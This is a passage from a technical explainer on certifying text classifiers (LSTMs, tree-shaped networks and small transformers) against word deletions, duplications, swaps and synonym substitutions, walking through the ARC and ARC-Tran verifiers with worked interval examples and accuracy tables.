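Both ends of the interval are exact, the lower coming from "to movies" and the upper from "to the film". This is because the new state increases with both the old state and the word's value. In each calculation, the lowest old state comes from a real prefix and the lowest word value from a real word. These can occur together, so the lowest new state can occur too. The interval still contains impossible values between its ends, such as 1.43, but they don't affect the result when the classifier compares the state with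 one threshold.

The same argument gives exact bounds in two earlier examples where other methods gave loose ones. For the string (1, 2, 3, 4) with up to two deletions, a separate box for every slot bounded the sum by [3, 15]. A recurrent network with the update h + x computes the same sum, and ARC's final entries are 10 with no deletions, [6, 9] with one and [3, 7] with two. Their join is the true range, [3, 10]. For "cc" with one predecessor and one successor substitution, the dilated hull gave [4, 8] because it allowed the same rule to apply twice. ARC counts the uses of each rule separately and gives the exact range, [5, 7].

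### One formula for every kind of edit

The recurrence handles deletions and insertions without special cases. The numbers s and t determine which earlier entry it uses, and f determines what the network processes next.

| Edit | s → t | Processed next | Earlier entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | xⱼ | H(i − 1, j − 1, S′) |
| Delete a symbol | 1 → 0 | nothing | H(i, j − 1, S′ − T) |
| Substitute a symbol | 1 → 1 | a replacement for xⱼ | H(i − 1, j − 1, S′ − T) |
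| Duplicate a word | 1 → 2 | xⱼ, xⱼ | H(i − 2, j − 1, S′ − T) |
| Insert a neighbouring key | 1 → 2 | xⱼ, then a neighbour of xⱼ | H(i − 2, j − 1, S′ − T) |
| Swap neighbours | 2 → 2 | xⱼ, xⱼ₋₁ | H(i − 2, j − 2, S′ − T) |
| Shorten "one of the best" to "the best" | 4 → 2 | "the", "best" | H(i − 2, j − 4, S′ − T) |

If substitution is the only rule, i always equals j. Zhang and colleagues say this special case is the dynamic program of Xu and colleagues.

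In the toy network, suppose the only edit is to duplicate one word. Duplicating a word in "to the" gives either "to to the", with states 0.2, 0.3 and 0.55, or "to the the", with states 0.2, 0.5 and 0.65. The entry H(3, 2, {one duplication}) is therefore [0.55, 0.65], and processing "movie" from there gives [1.275, 1.325]. The duplicated word could also be "movie" itself. In that case, the network starts from the unedited state 0.5 and reaches 1.25 after the first "movie" and 1.625 after the second. The final entry is the join of both results, [1.275, 1.625].

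Now suppose the only edit swaps two neighbouring words. If it swaps the first two, the network processes "the to movie" and ends at 1.2. If it swaps the last two, the verifier goes back to 0.2, the state after "to", and processes "movie" and then "the", which gives 1.1 and then 0.95. The final entry is [0.95, 1.2]. In both examples, the words after the edit enter the calculation as exact values, and only the state is an interval. With one box per slot, every word after a possible deletion would have its own interval.

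When a replacement has several symbols, ILSTM processes one box for each symbol, so the bound can include strings that the rule does not allow. If a rule replaces "New York" with "Los Angeles" or "San Francisco", the first box covers "Los" and "San" and the second covers "Angeles" and "Francisco", so the bound also includes "Los Francisco". This does not happen with rules that allow every combination, such as the film-review rule that rewrites "the movie" as "the", "this" or "a" followed by "movie" or "film".

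### Why the table stays small

With three indices, the table might seem to grow with the square of the text's length, because i and j can each be as large as the length. But each rule changes the length by a fixed amount, so j and S′ together determine i:

i = j + Σₖ (tₖ − sₖ) × (uses of Tₖ in S′).

All other entries are empty. For example, after two deletions and one duplication, an edited string made from the first ten words must have 10 − 2 + 1 = 9 words. An entry that meets this condition can still be empty. In the worked example, H(2, 2, {one substitution}) is empty because "movie" has not yet appeared.

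For each S′, there is therefore at most one non-empty entry for every value of j from 0 to len(x). The table grows linearly with the length of the text and has at most

(len(x) + 1) × (δ₁ + 1) × … × (δₙ + 1)

non-empty entries. Each entry takes one step of the interval LSTM for the untouched case, plus tₖ steps for each rule that applies.

For a 30-word sentence with four synonyms per word and budgets of two duplications and two synonym substitutions, S′ has nine possible values. Each word needs nine steps for the case where it is left unchanged, at most 12 for duplications (six of the nine values include a duplication, and each takes two steps), and at most six for substitutions. The total is at most 27 steps per word, or 810 for the sentence, and each step takes about as much computation as two ordinary LSTM steps. The specification allows up to 2,885,506 strings. Doubling the sentence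 length would double the number of steps ARC needs but multiply the number of strings by about 17.

Zhang and colleagues state the cost as

O(len(x) · n · δ₁ · … · δₙ)

evaluations of the LSTM cell. Counting the combinations of edits directly gives the product of (δᵢ + 1) instead of δᵢ. For a fixed number of rules the difference is only a constant factor, because δᵢ + 1 is at most 2δᵢ. With many small budgets, however, the constant can be large. The film-review specification has four rules with a budget of one and one rule with a budget of two. The product of the budgets is 2, but S′ can take 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 values.

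Adding rules therefore increases the computation more than lengthening the text does. Ten rules with a budget of one each give 1,024 values of S′, and each further rule at least doubles that number. The paper says the factor that depends on the rules and budgets is typically small, which is true of its own specifications, most of which have two rules.

Every step of the recurrence refers to an entry with a smaller j, since each rule consumes at least one symbol. A graphics processor can therefore compute the entries for all values of S′ at one position in parallel. Zhang and colleagues wrote a general implementation for arbitrary rules and faster ones for stop-word deletion, duplication and synonym substitution that make better use of this parallelism. They used the general implementation only for the film-review specification.

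### The interval LSTM cell

ARC takes its interval version of the LSTM from Jia and colleagues, who derived it for word substitutions. An LSTM's state consists of two vectors, a hidden state h and a cell state c, and so far h has stood for both together. At each step, the cell computes three gates, p, q and r, and a candidate v from the current symbol x and the previous hidden state:

p = σ(W₁x + U₁h + b₁), q = σ(W₂x + U₂h + b₂), r = σ(W₃x + U₃h + b₃),

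v = tanh(W₄x + U₄h + b₄).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1 and never decreases. The gates then determine how much of the old cell state to keep, how much of the candidate to add and how much of the result to output:

new c = p · c + q · v, and new h = r · tanh(new c),

where the products multiply vectors coordinate by coordinate.

The interval version bounds tanh and the products by the rules given earlier, and treats σ like tanh. For a weighted sum with weights w and constant b, whose inputs lie between l and u, it computes a centre and a half-width:

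centre = ½ w · (l + u) + b, half-width = ½ |w| · (u − l).

The result is the centre plus or minus the half-width, so computing it takes one ordinary weighted sum and another with the absolute values of the weights.

The table shows the calculation for one step of an invented LSTM in which every quantity is a single number, with x in [0.9, 1.2], h in [0.2, 0.4] and c in [0.3, 0.5].

| Quantity | Formula | Interval, rounded |
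|---|---|---|
| p | σ(x − 2h) | [0.52, 0.69] |
| q | σ(x + h − 1) | [0.52, 0.65] |
| v | tanh(x − 1) | [−0.10, 0.20] |
| new c | p · c + q · v | [0.09, 0.47] |
| r | σ(x + h) | [0.75, 0.83] |
| new h | r · tanh(new c) | [0.07, 0.37] |

If x, h and c vary freely in their intervals, the true range of the new hidden state is about [0.08, 0.35]. The computed interval is about a tenth too wide because the same numbers enter several gates. Gate p is largest when h = 0.2 and q when h = 0.4, but the interval calculation uses both maxima at once.

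### Why a real LSTM's bounds are loose

The interval endpoints in the "to the movie" example were exact because the toy network's state was one number and its update had no products. A real LSTM has many numbers in its state, and its update multiplies values together. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained have 100 numbers in the hidden state and another 100 in the cell state.

When the state has more than one number, a join can mix coordinates from the states of different strings, just as the box around "movie" and "film" mixed coordinates of the two words.

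Gates make this worse because they multiply numbers that come from the same string. Suppose one prefix gives a gate value of 0.2 and a cell value of 1.0, while another gives a gate value of 0.8 and a cell value of 0.25. Both products are 0.2. After a join, the verifier keeps only the ranges [0.2, 0.8] for the gate and [0.25, 1.0] for the cell, so it bounds the product by [0.05, 0.8]. The next step starts from this wider interval, so the bounds can get looser with every word.

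ARC joins the final entries into F̂ before the classifier's remaining layers, but a verifier could avoid this last join by passing each final box through those layers separately and keeping the largest upper bound on the loss. This bound would also be sound, and never looser than ARC's. It would take one run of the last layers for each value of S′, which is little work compared with filling the table. The joins inside the table are harder to avoid, because without them the number of states would again grow with the number of strings.

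The recurrence does not depend on intervals. Zhang and colleagues note that ARC could use other abstractions, such as zonotopes. Any replacement would need its own sound version of the LSTM cell and its own join.

### Why the bound is sound

ARC's central theorem is that F̂ contains F, so no permitted string leads to a final state outside the box. The proof has three parts.

The first part shows that the recurrence produces exactly the sets in the definition of H. The two cases cover every edited string, since either a rule replaced the end of the input or no rule did. Removing the last symbol or the last replacement leaves a string that belongs to an earlier entry. Conversely, appending an untouched symbol or a permitted replacement to a string from the earlier entry gives a legal string, because the new match lies entirely after the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a proof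 by induction on i, j and S′, starting from H(0, 0, ∅).

The second part shows that the final entries together make up F. Every string in S(x) is produced by applying each rule an exact number of times within its budget, and these counts form one of the values of S′. If the string has length i, its final state is in H(i, len(x), S′).

The third part adds the intervals, again by induction. The induction hypothesis is that every earlier box contains all the states in the corresponding set. Each state in H(i, j, S′) comes from applying one step of the recurrence to an earlier state h and either xⱼ or a replacement r. The state h lies in its box by assumption, and the embedding of xⱼ or r lies in its box by construction. Because ILSTM is sound, its output contains the new state, and a join can only enlarge that output. Therefore Ĥ(i, j, S′) contains every state in H(i, j, S′), and F̂ contains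 F.

If the upper bound on the loss computed from F̂ is negative, it is therefore a certificate. Unlike the loss estimate in A3T, this bound covers all the rules, including those that change the string's length.

### Training with the bound

As with other interval bounds, an ordinary training algorithm can differentiate ARC's bound. At a join, the gradient follows whichever branch supplied the end of the interval. In the toy network, the lower end of F̂ comes from "to movies" and equals

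0.5 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.0.

If the classifier needed a final state above 1.1, the upper bound on its loss would be 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1. Raising the value of "movies" by 0.1 would reduce the bound by 0.1, and raising "to" by the same amount would reduce it by 0.05. The gradient here comes from the worst real string, but different coordinates of an LSTM's box can come from different strings. Training may therefore also have to correct errors on combinations of coordinates that no real string produces.

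Like Jia and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues minimise a weighted combination of the ordinary loss and the bound, where λ is the bound's weight. A second parameter, ε, controls the size of the boxes around synonyms. Both parameters start at zero, rise to their maximum over T₁ epochs (passes through the training data), and stay there for another T₂ epochs.

| Setting | Value for the LSTM experiments on SST2 |
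|---|---|
| T₁, both parameters rising | 16 epochs |
| T₂, both at their maximum | 8 epochs |
| Maximum of λ with several kinds of edit | chosen between 0.5 and 1.0 in steps of 0.1 |
| Maximum of λ with synonym substitution only | 0.8, following Jia and colleagues |
| Maximum of ε | the budget for synonym substitutions |

For two stop-word deletions and two synonym substitutions, ε has a maximum of 2. For two deletions and two duplications, its maximum is 0 because there are no synonym boxes to enlarge. In that case, only λ introduces the worst-case loss gradually, and the bound covers every permitted deletion and duplication as soon as λ is above zero.

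Zhang and colleagues do not compare schedules for ARC. Jia and colleagues tested schedules for an LSTM on 1,000 IMDB reviews from the development set, and their full results show how the two settings interact.

| Box size | Weight of the bound | Certified accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| grows gradually | rises gradually | 62.5 |
| grows gradually | constant | 63.0 |
| full from the start | rises gradually | 43.7 |
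| full from the start | constant | 62.0 |

Using full-size boxes from the start hurt the LSTM only when the weight of the bound rose gradually. The convolutional network instead did worst, at 65.3%, when box size and weight were both constant. Zhang and colleagues' schedule, which increases both, was close to the best for the LSTM, though this test covered only substitutions.

A small experiment by Jia and colleagues suggests that training can also keep the intervals from losing information over several steps. They trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same. Any word in the vocabulary could replace each word in between, so the network had to remember the first word and ignore everything up to the last. It reached a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 test examples of 3 to 10 words. The schedule mattered here too, because training got stuck at a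 poor solution unless the bound was introduced gradually. They trained for 50 epochs without the bound, then spent 50 more introducing it. The network also needed a larger state, of 300 numbers. The result shows only that an LSTM can learn to keep its bounds tight, since the task has a simple rule and ten words is much shorter than a film review.

ARC can also do the bounding in A3T. The user chooses which rules ARC should bound, and the training program enumerates the strings that the other rules allow. Duplication can then be one of the bounded rules, which was impossible with the dilated hull. After training, the verifier can still issue certificates for the whole specification by running ARC on all the rules.

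## Extension to bidirectional, tree-shaped and transformer classifiers

ARC relies on two properties of an ordinary LSTM. The network reads the text in one direction, and its state after a given number of symbols depends only on those symbols. The state table has to change for classifiers that lack one or both of these properties.

### Reading in both directions

A bidirectional LSTM, or Bi-LSTM, runs one LSTM from left to right and another, with its own weights, from right to left. The classifier uses the states of both. For the backward LSTM, Zhang and colleagues reverse the input string and every rule. If xᴿ is the string x written backwards, a rule T = (φ, f) becomes Tᴿ = (φᴿ, fᴿ), where

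φᴿ(x) = φ(xᴿ) and fᴿ(x) = {zᴿ : z in f(xᴿ)}.

For the backward direction, a rule that replaces "New York" with "Los Angeles" becomes one that replaces "York New" with "Angeles Los", and an insertion that puts a neighbouring key after a letter becomes one that puts it before the letter. Swaps and edits that turn one word into at most one other word stay the same. Since the rule language applies all edits in parallel to the original string, the reversed rules produce exactly the strings in S(x), written backwards. The verifier fills one state table for each direction, so the work doubles.

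The two tables lose some information about which states belong together. For example, we can run the toy network from the previous section in both directions, with the update 0.5h + x and the values 0.2 for "to", 0.4 for "the" and 1.0 for "movie". Deleting one stop word from "to the movie" gives either "the movie" or "to movie".

| String | Forward state | Backward state | Forward minus backward |
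|---|---|---|---|
| the movie | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| to movie | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The tables give [1.1, 1.2] for the forward state and [0.7, 0.9] for the backward state. If the classifier subtracts the backward state from the forward state, interval arithmetic gives [0.2, 0.5], because it can combine the forward state of one string with the backward state of the other.

### Dividing the budget between two branches

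A Tree-LSTM works on a parse tree, which groups the words of a sentence into phrases and those phrases into larger ones. The network computes a state for each word, then repeatedly combines the states of two neighbouring phrases into one until it reaches the root. The classifier uses the root's state.

The rules now edit the tree. A synonym substitution changes the word at a leaf. A duplication replaces the leaf with a subtree that contains the word twice. If a rule deletes a stop word, the word's sibling replaces their parent.

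The state table no longer needs positions. Its entry H(v, S′) contains every state that the subtree under node v can produce when the rules have made exactly the edits S′ inside it. If v has the children v₁ and v₂, some of these edits happened under v₁ and the rest under v₂. The verifier has to consider every way of dividing them:

H(v, S′) = union, over all divisions S′ = A + B, of { TreeLSTM(h, g) : h in H(v₁, A), g in H(v₂, B) }.

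For two duplications there are three divisions, since the left branch can contain none, one or both of them.

These divisions make trees require more computation than sequences. For a single rule with budget δ, S′ can take δ + 1 values, and k uses of the rule can be divided in k + 1 ways, so the verifier combines (δ + 1)(δ + 2)/2 pairs of entries at each node. With two rules the numbers multiply. Budgets of two give 6 × 6 = 36 combinations at each node to compute nine entries, and budgets of five give 441 combinations. A 30-word sentence has 29 nodes where two branches meet, so budgets of two require 1,044 combinations in total.

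Zhang and colleagues state that the analysis takes O(size · (δ₁ · … · δₙ)²) evaluations of the cell, where size is the size of the tree. For an ordinary LSTM, the product of the budgets is not squared, because each step adds at most one new edit and the budgets don't have to be divided between subtrees.

Deletions need an additional case. Suppose the tree for "to the movie" first groups "to the" and then adds "movie", and a toy cell averages its two children's states. The rules allow up to two stop-word deletions.

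| Deletions | State of the phrase "to the" | State of the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| one | [0.2, 0.4] | [0.6, 0.7] |
| two | no phrase left | 1.0 |

After two deletions the phrase is gone, so its entry is empty and the formula for combining branches has nothing to combine. A verifier that used only this formula would bound the root's state by [0.6, 0.7]. That interval excludes 1.0, the state for the string "movie", so the verifier could issue a false certificate.

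The extra case applies when the subtree under v₁ contains only stop words, m in total, and S′ includes at least m deletions. The rules can then delete the whole subtree, which is a single stop word when m = 1, and v takes the state of its other child, v₂. H(v, S′) therefore also includes H(v₂, S′ minus m deletions), and the same holds with the children exchanged.

Zhang and colleagues give tree equations only for deleting stop words, duplicating words and substituting synonyms. Swapping neighbouring words is harder to add, because the two words can belong to different branches of the tree. The certificate also assumes that the edited sentence keeps the original's tree, apart from the edit itself. A deployed classifier would normally parse the edited sentence again, and the parser might group its words differently.

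Training Tree-LSTMs also needed a smaller maximum weight on the bound. Zhang and colleagues chose a value between 0.05 and 0.10, about a tenth of the values they used for LSTMs and Bi-LSTMs.

### States inside an unfinished edit

Some recurrent classifiers use the state after every symbol instead of only the final state. They may average the states, or use attention to give some of them more weight. The verifier then needs a bound on Hᵢ, the set of all states that the network can be in after i symbols.

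Collecting every entry of the state table that has i symbols written can miss states that occur partway through an edit. For "to the" with one permitted swap, the only non-empty entry for i = 1 contains the state after "to". The swapped string begins with "the", but the table has no entry for the state after that word, because it records the state only after both words of the replacement.

With the toy recurrent network and a classifier that averages the two states, the missing entry is enough to make the bound unsound.

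| String | State after one word | State after two words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| the to | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The ordinary table gives 0.2 for the first state and [0.4, 0.5] for the second, so the verifier bounds the average by [0.3, 0.35]. The swapped string's average lies outside this interval. Adding the missing state widens the first state's interval to [0.2, 0.4] and the bound on the average to [0.3, 0.45], which contains the averages of both strings.

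In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues define an enlarged table G that includes such states. One can build it from the ordinary table by stopping partway through each replacement:

G(i, j, S′) = H(i, j, S′) ∪ { LSTM(r₁…r_l, h) : r in fₖ(xₐ…xⱼ), h in H(i − l, j − sₖ, S′ − Tₖ) },

for every rule Tₖ that applies and every l from 1 to tₖ − 1. As before, a = j − sₖ + 1. The set Hᵢ is then the union of G(i, j, S′) over all j and S′. This covers every case, because the first i symbols of an edited string end either between two edits or inside one. The network passes through the extra states anyway while it processes a replacement, so the verifier only has to store them.

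The appendix gives a looser recurrence that also continues from unfinished edits. For example, it can process "movie" right after the "the" of a half-finished swap in "to the movie", although no permitted string begins with "the movie". It also omits deletions, because it counts the symbols of each replacement from one and a deletion has none. This omission is probably a slip in the notation, since the definition of G includes deletions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the enlarged table requires more computation than the ordinary one, by a factor equal to the length of the longest replacement.

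### Two obstacles in transformers

Attention does not by itself account for word order, so a transformer usually adds a position encoding to each word's embedding. If tⱼ is the embedding of the j-th word and pⱼ the encoding of position j, the first layer receives tⱼ + pⱼ. Deleting a word shifts the position of every later word and so changes the first layer's input for each of them, whereas in an LSTM it changes only the state from which they are processed.

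The second problem is that an attention layer compares the current position with each of the others separately so, unlike an LSTM, it has no single earlier state to look up in a table.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, avoided both obstacles by keeping the length fixed. They choose one or two positions in a sentence and let the embedding at each move up to ε in any direction. Their verifier looks for the largest ε at which it can prove the label stays the same. The proof covers a word substitution if the substitute's embedding lies within that distance of the original word's embedding.

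Attention multiplies numbers that depend on the same inputs, and plain intervals lose this relation. Shi and colleagues instead bound each product by linear functions. For x in [l₁, u₁] and y in [l₂, u₂], they use

l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂ ≤ xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂.

Suppose x lies in [1, 2] and y = 3 − x, so y also lies in [1, 2]. The product xy ranges from 2 to 2.25. Interval arithmetic treats x and y as independent and gives [1, 4]. The lower linear bound is x + y − 1, which equals 2 for every x. The upper bound is 2x + y − 2 = x + 1, which is at most 3. The linear bounds therefore give [2, 3].

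These functions require much more computation than intervals, because every output of an attention layer depends on every position. The usual procedure traces the bounds backwards through the network and computes a matrix for each pair of positions. Shi and colleagues carry the bounds forwards through the attention layers, as functions of the few embeddings that can change, and trace them backwards through the rest. On a small transformer for Yelp reviews, the combined method took 26 seconds instead of 140, and the certified distance fell from 0.867 to 0.866.

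The following results are for one changed position in SST sentences and use Euclidean distance. Each figure is for the most vulnerable position in a sentence, averaged over ten sentences. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word that changes the label, found by trying every word in the vocabulary, so no certified distance can exceed it.

| Layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
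|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00024 | 0.418 | 0.560 |
| 2 | 0.00000036 | 0.305 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.00000000057 | 0.169 | 0.497 |

Each extra layer reduced the distance that intervals could certify by a factor of more than 600. The linear bounds degraded much less on SST, but on Yelp with three layers they certified only 5% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word. Shi and colleagues had trained these networks from scratch and removed part of the layer normalization, a step that rescales the numbers at each position. They considered BERT too hard to verify tightly.

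Their method cannot handle insertions or deletions. To cover a deletion by moving embeddings, the verifier would have to let the embedding at every later position move as far as the next word's embedding. This would have the same weakness as the per-slot boxes described earlier.

*Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl et al., 2020) addresses one change of length, word deletion. According to Zhang, it uses interval bound propagation to verify models based on decomposable attention. Decomposable attention compares the words of two texts with each other and adds up the results. In its basic form it has no position encodings, so deleting a word removes that word's terms from the sums and leaves the other words' embeddings unchanged. A verifier can therefore represent a deletable word by letting its terms range from zero to their full size. This does not work for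 a transformer with position encodings, and it does not cover insertions.

### Keeping track of positions

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues adapted ARC to decoder-only transformers, in which each position uses only itself and the positions before it. Their method, ARC-Tran, cannot handle bidirectional transformers such as BERT. There, the vector at the third word also depends on the tenth, so the verifier cannot finish the calculation for a prefix until the later edits are determined. A Bi-LSTM also reads in both directions, but Zhang points out that its two passes do not feed into each other.

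The first obstacle turns out to be easy to remove. The state table's indices already give both positions, i in the edited string and j in the input. ARC-Tran stores word embeddings and position encodings separately and adds them only when it knows both indices:

e(i, j) = tⱼ + pᵢ.

If a rule deletes "to" from "to the", then "the" is second in the input but first in the output, so its embedding is t₂ + p₁. Applying ARC to the usual embeddings would use t₂ + p₂, which the transformer never receives for this string. Because both indices are exact, the correction doesn't widen any interval.

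### Attention as a running average

For the second obstacle, consider the attention output at the last position n of a string. The network computes a query qₙ from the last word, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from every word i. The output is the weighted average

Σᵢ vᵢ exp(qₙ·kᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(qₙ·kᵢ).

The verifier could store the complete list of queries, keys and values instead of a single state. This takes more memory, by a factor that grows with the length of the text, and makes the joins much less precise. Suppose the input is "good film", the only synonyms are "fine" for "good" and "movie" for "film", and the table entry covers exactly one substitution. The entry contains the lists for "fine film" and "good movie". Joining them position by position gives one box around "good" and "fine" and another around "film" and "movie", so the result also contains "fine movie", which uses two substitutions.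 In a long review, the joined list would allow every word to change at once, so the substitution budget would have no effect.

ARC-Tran instead computes the weighted average one word at a time. It needs two running quantities. The first, gᵢ, is the logarithm of the total weight so far, and the second, fᵢ, is the average so far. They start at g₁ = qₙ·k₁ and f₁ = v₁, and each further word updates them by

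gᵢ = log(exp(gᵢ₋₁) + exp(qₙ·kᵢ)),

fᵢ = vᵢ σ(qₙ·kᵢ − gᵢ₋₁) + fᵢ₋₁ σ(gᵢ₋₁ − qₙ·kᵢ),

where σ is the sigmoid. The first sigmoid is the new word's share of the total weight, and the second is the share of all the earlier words together. For example, take three words with the weights 1, 2 and 1 and the values 10, 4 and 2.

| Word | Weight | Value | Total weight so far | Share of the new word | Average so far |
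|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2/3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 5 |

Computing the average directly gives the same result, (10 + 8 + 2)/4 = 5. Zhang and colleagues prove by induction that the two results are always equal. If fᵢ₋₁ is the correct average of the first i − 1 words, then multiplying it by those words' share of the new total weight and adding the new word's value times its own share gives the correct average of the first i words.

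Each step needs only the previous f and g, so the pair can replace the LSTM's state in ARC's table. This recurrence is the basis for the paper's claim that a one-layer decoder-only transformer is equivalent to a two-layer recurrent network, with g as the first layer and f as the second.

The equivalence holds only if the query qₙ is available in advance, because qₙ appears at every step but comes from the last word, which a normal recurrent network has not yet read when it processes the first. The recurrence computes the output for that one query, and a different query requires a new run from the beginning. This matters for a verifier when a rule can replace the last word or change the string's length, since the query then changes too. Neither the paper nor Zhang explains how the table handles this. A sound solution would be to fill the table once for each possible last word and final length.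 With one synonym rule and up to two duplications, there are only three lengths and a handful of last words to consider.

### Interval bounds for the average

In the interval version, g causes little difficulty, because it increases with both the old total and the new score. The update of f is harder. Its two shares always add up to one, but intervals treat them as independent. Suppose the average so far is 10, the new value is 4 and the new word's share lies in [0.5, 0.7]. The real result lies between 5.8 and 7. Intervals give

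4 · [0.5, 0.7] + 10 · [0.3, 0.5] = [5, 7.8],

which includes combinations in which the shares add up to 0.8 or 1.2.

Zhang and colleagues reduce this error by writing the same update in two other ways:

fᵢ = fᵢ₋₁ + (vᵢ − fᵢ₋₁) σ(qₙ·kᵢ − gᵢ₋₁),

fᵢ = vᵢ + (fᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ) σ(gᵢ₋₁ − qₙ·kᵢ).

In the example, both forms give exactly [5.8, 7]. If only the old average is uncertain and lies in [9, 10], the first form gives [4.8, 7.5] and the second gives the exact range, [5.5, 7]. If only the new value is uncertain, the first form is exact. The verifier computes both intervals and keeps their intersection, which is sound because the true result lies in both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that zonotopes might give tighter bounds, because they can represent the constraint that the shares add up to one.

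### What ARC-Tran proved

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on SST2 with a one-layer transformer that has two attention heads. The classifier passes the output at the last position through two further layers. The specification allows up to two word duplications and two synonym substitutions. The prototype implements only these two rules, not deletion, so the experiment does not cover edits that shorten a string.

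| Training | Ordinary accuracy, % | Certified accuracy, % | Exhaustive accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.90 | 9.06 | 63.32 |
| Random edits added to the data | 80.51 | 8.95 | 67.33 |
| Adversarial training, with HotFlip | 79.79 | 14.22 | 71.22 |
| ARC-Tran | 79.19 | 64.80 | 72.71 |

Training with ARC-Tran raised certified accuracy by more than 55 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point. The gain in real robustness was much smaller, with exhaustive accuracy 1.49 points (27 of the 1,821 test sentences) above that of HotFlip training. The paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

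An LSTM trained with ARC for the same specification had slightly higher ordinary accuracy, but the transformer's exhaustive accuracy was 8.7 points higher, and its certified accuracy was 6.1 points higher than the corrected LSTM figure in Zhang. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers may be more robust or easier to verify. Another possible explanation is that this particular transformer is simple. With a single layer, each key and value depends on one word and its position, so each head outputs a weighted average of separate contributions. A duplicated word or a synonym changes one or two terms of that average and slightly shifts the positions of the others. The transformer was also 8.2 points more robust than the LSTM when both were trained ordinarily, which fits this explanation.

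Depth is the main limitation. In a two-layer transformer, the second layer takes its keys and values from the first layer's outputs at every position. Each of those outputs has its own query, so it needs its own running average over all the words before it. For each new word, the network must compare a new query with all the earlier keys, and the averages stored for older queries can't be reused. A pair of running values is therefore no longer enough, and the verifier must store lists again.

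The prototype also omits layer normalization, which Zhang and colleagues leave for later work. Computing attention word by word is slower than the usual method, which handles all positions with one matrix multiplication on a graphics processor.

### Tighter bounds for a single attention head

More recent work has focused on why the bounds for attention are loose, keeping the number of tokens fixed. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) studies one attention head whose input vectors can each vary within a given region, and aims to bound a number computed linearly from the head's output, such as its contribution to the difference between two logits.

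According to Ataei, the main difficulty comes from the product of query and key when both can vary, rather than from the softmax. Finding the exact worst case is then NP-hard for boxes, even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, an efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case for boxes and ellipsoids. If each token instead comes from a list of permitted substitutes, an efficient algorithm can find it for any query.

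For the harder cases, Ataei replaces the exact problem with a convex one that a standard solver can handle. The error from this replacement shrinks with the square of the size of the permitted change. Halving the change cuts the error to about a quarter but only halves the output's range, so the bound becomes relatively more accurate for small changes. Interval bounds do not have this property because their error shrinks only in proportion to the change.

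Ataei tested the method on every attention head of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The bounds were tighter on every head than those of CROWN, a standard method based on linear functions, typically by a factor of four to twenty. They apply to individual heads, so they do not certify the prediction of the whole model. The method also assumes a fixed number of tokens, so it does not cover insertions or deletions. The same limitation applies to work by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, which Ataei cites for the tightest softmax bounds obtainable from intervals on a given set of scores.

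The case of listed substitutions nevertheless suggests a way to improve on ARC-Tran's intervals. For a fixed query, let word i have the weight wᵢ and the value hᵢ. The weighted average exceeds a threshold c exactly when

Σᵢ wᵢ (hᵢ − c) > 0.

Each word contributes a separate term to this sum, so the verifier can find the worst case by choosing the largest term at each position independently. Suppose the first word has weight 1 and value 2, or weight 3 and value 3 after substitution, and the second has weight 1 and value 4, or weight 2 and value 5 after substitution. For c = 4.2, the terms are −2.2 and −3.6 for the first word, and −0.2 and 1.6 for the second. The largest sum is −2.2 + 1.6 = −0.6, so none of the four strings has a weighted average above 4.2. The largest average is 4.

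ARC's state table could compute the same maximum for rules that change the length. Each entry would store the largest sum so far instead of an interval, and the indices i and j would give the right position encoding for every term. Keeping only the larger of two sums does not change the final maximum, so the result would respect every budget and be exact, though exact only for one head, one query and one linear combination of that head's outputs. ARC-Tran's classifier has two heads followed by further layers, and combining the results for separate heads would bring back some of the looseness.

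## What ARC certifies, at what cost, and where its bounds are loose

Zhang and colleagues tested ARC in 2021 on film reviews, mostly the single sentences of SST2. The Tree-LSTM experiments use SST, which has a parse tree for every sentence and five labels instead of two. Some tests of synonym substitution use the full-length reviews in IMDB. The three word-level rules are deleting a stop word, duplicating a word and substituting a synonym. Each main specification combines two of these rules and allows each to be applied up to twice.

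### Proofs for LSTMs

The table gives the results for LSTMs on SST2, in per cent.

| Rules | Training | Ordinary accuracy | HotFlip accuracy | Exhaustive accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete, synonym | Ordinary | 84.6 | 71.9 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| delete, synonym | Random edits | 84.0 | 77.0 | 74.4 | 5.5 |
| delete, synonym | HotFlip | 84.0 | 78.7 | 74.6 | 4.3 |
| delete, synonym | ARC | 82.5 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
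| duplicate, synonym | Ordinary | 84.6 | 64.0 | 55.1 | 0.5 |
| duplicate, synonym | Random edits | 84.7 | 70.2 | 61.5 | 0.3 |
| duplicate, synonym | HotFlip | 82.5 | 75.9 | 62.0 | 0.0 |
| duplicate, synonym | ARC | 80.2 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
| delete, duplicate | Ordinary | 84.6 | 73.7 | 65.2 | 1.2 |
| delete, duplicate | Random edits | 84.5 | 75.4 | 68.3 | 0.4 |
| delete, duplicate | HotFlip | 84.4 | 80.6 | 68.7 | 0.0 |
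| delete, duplicate | ARC | 82.6 | 78.6 | 74.6 | 69.4 |

With deletions and synonyms, the ARC-trained network classifies 82.5% of the test sentences correctly. These include the 72.5% of all test sentences that ARC certifies as robust, another 4.5% that are robust but that ARC cannot prove robust, and 5.5% for which the network misclassifies some permitted variant.

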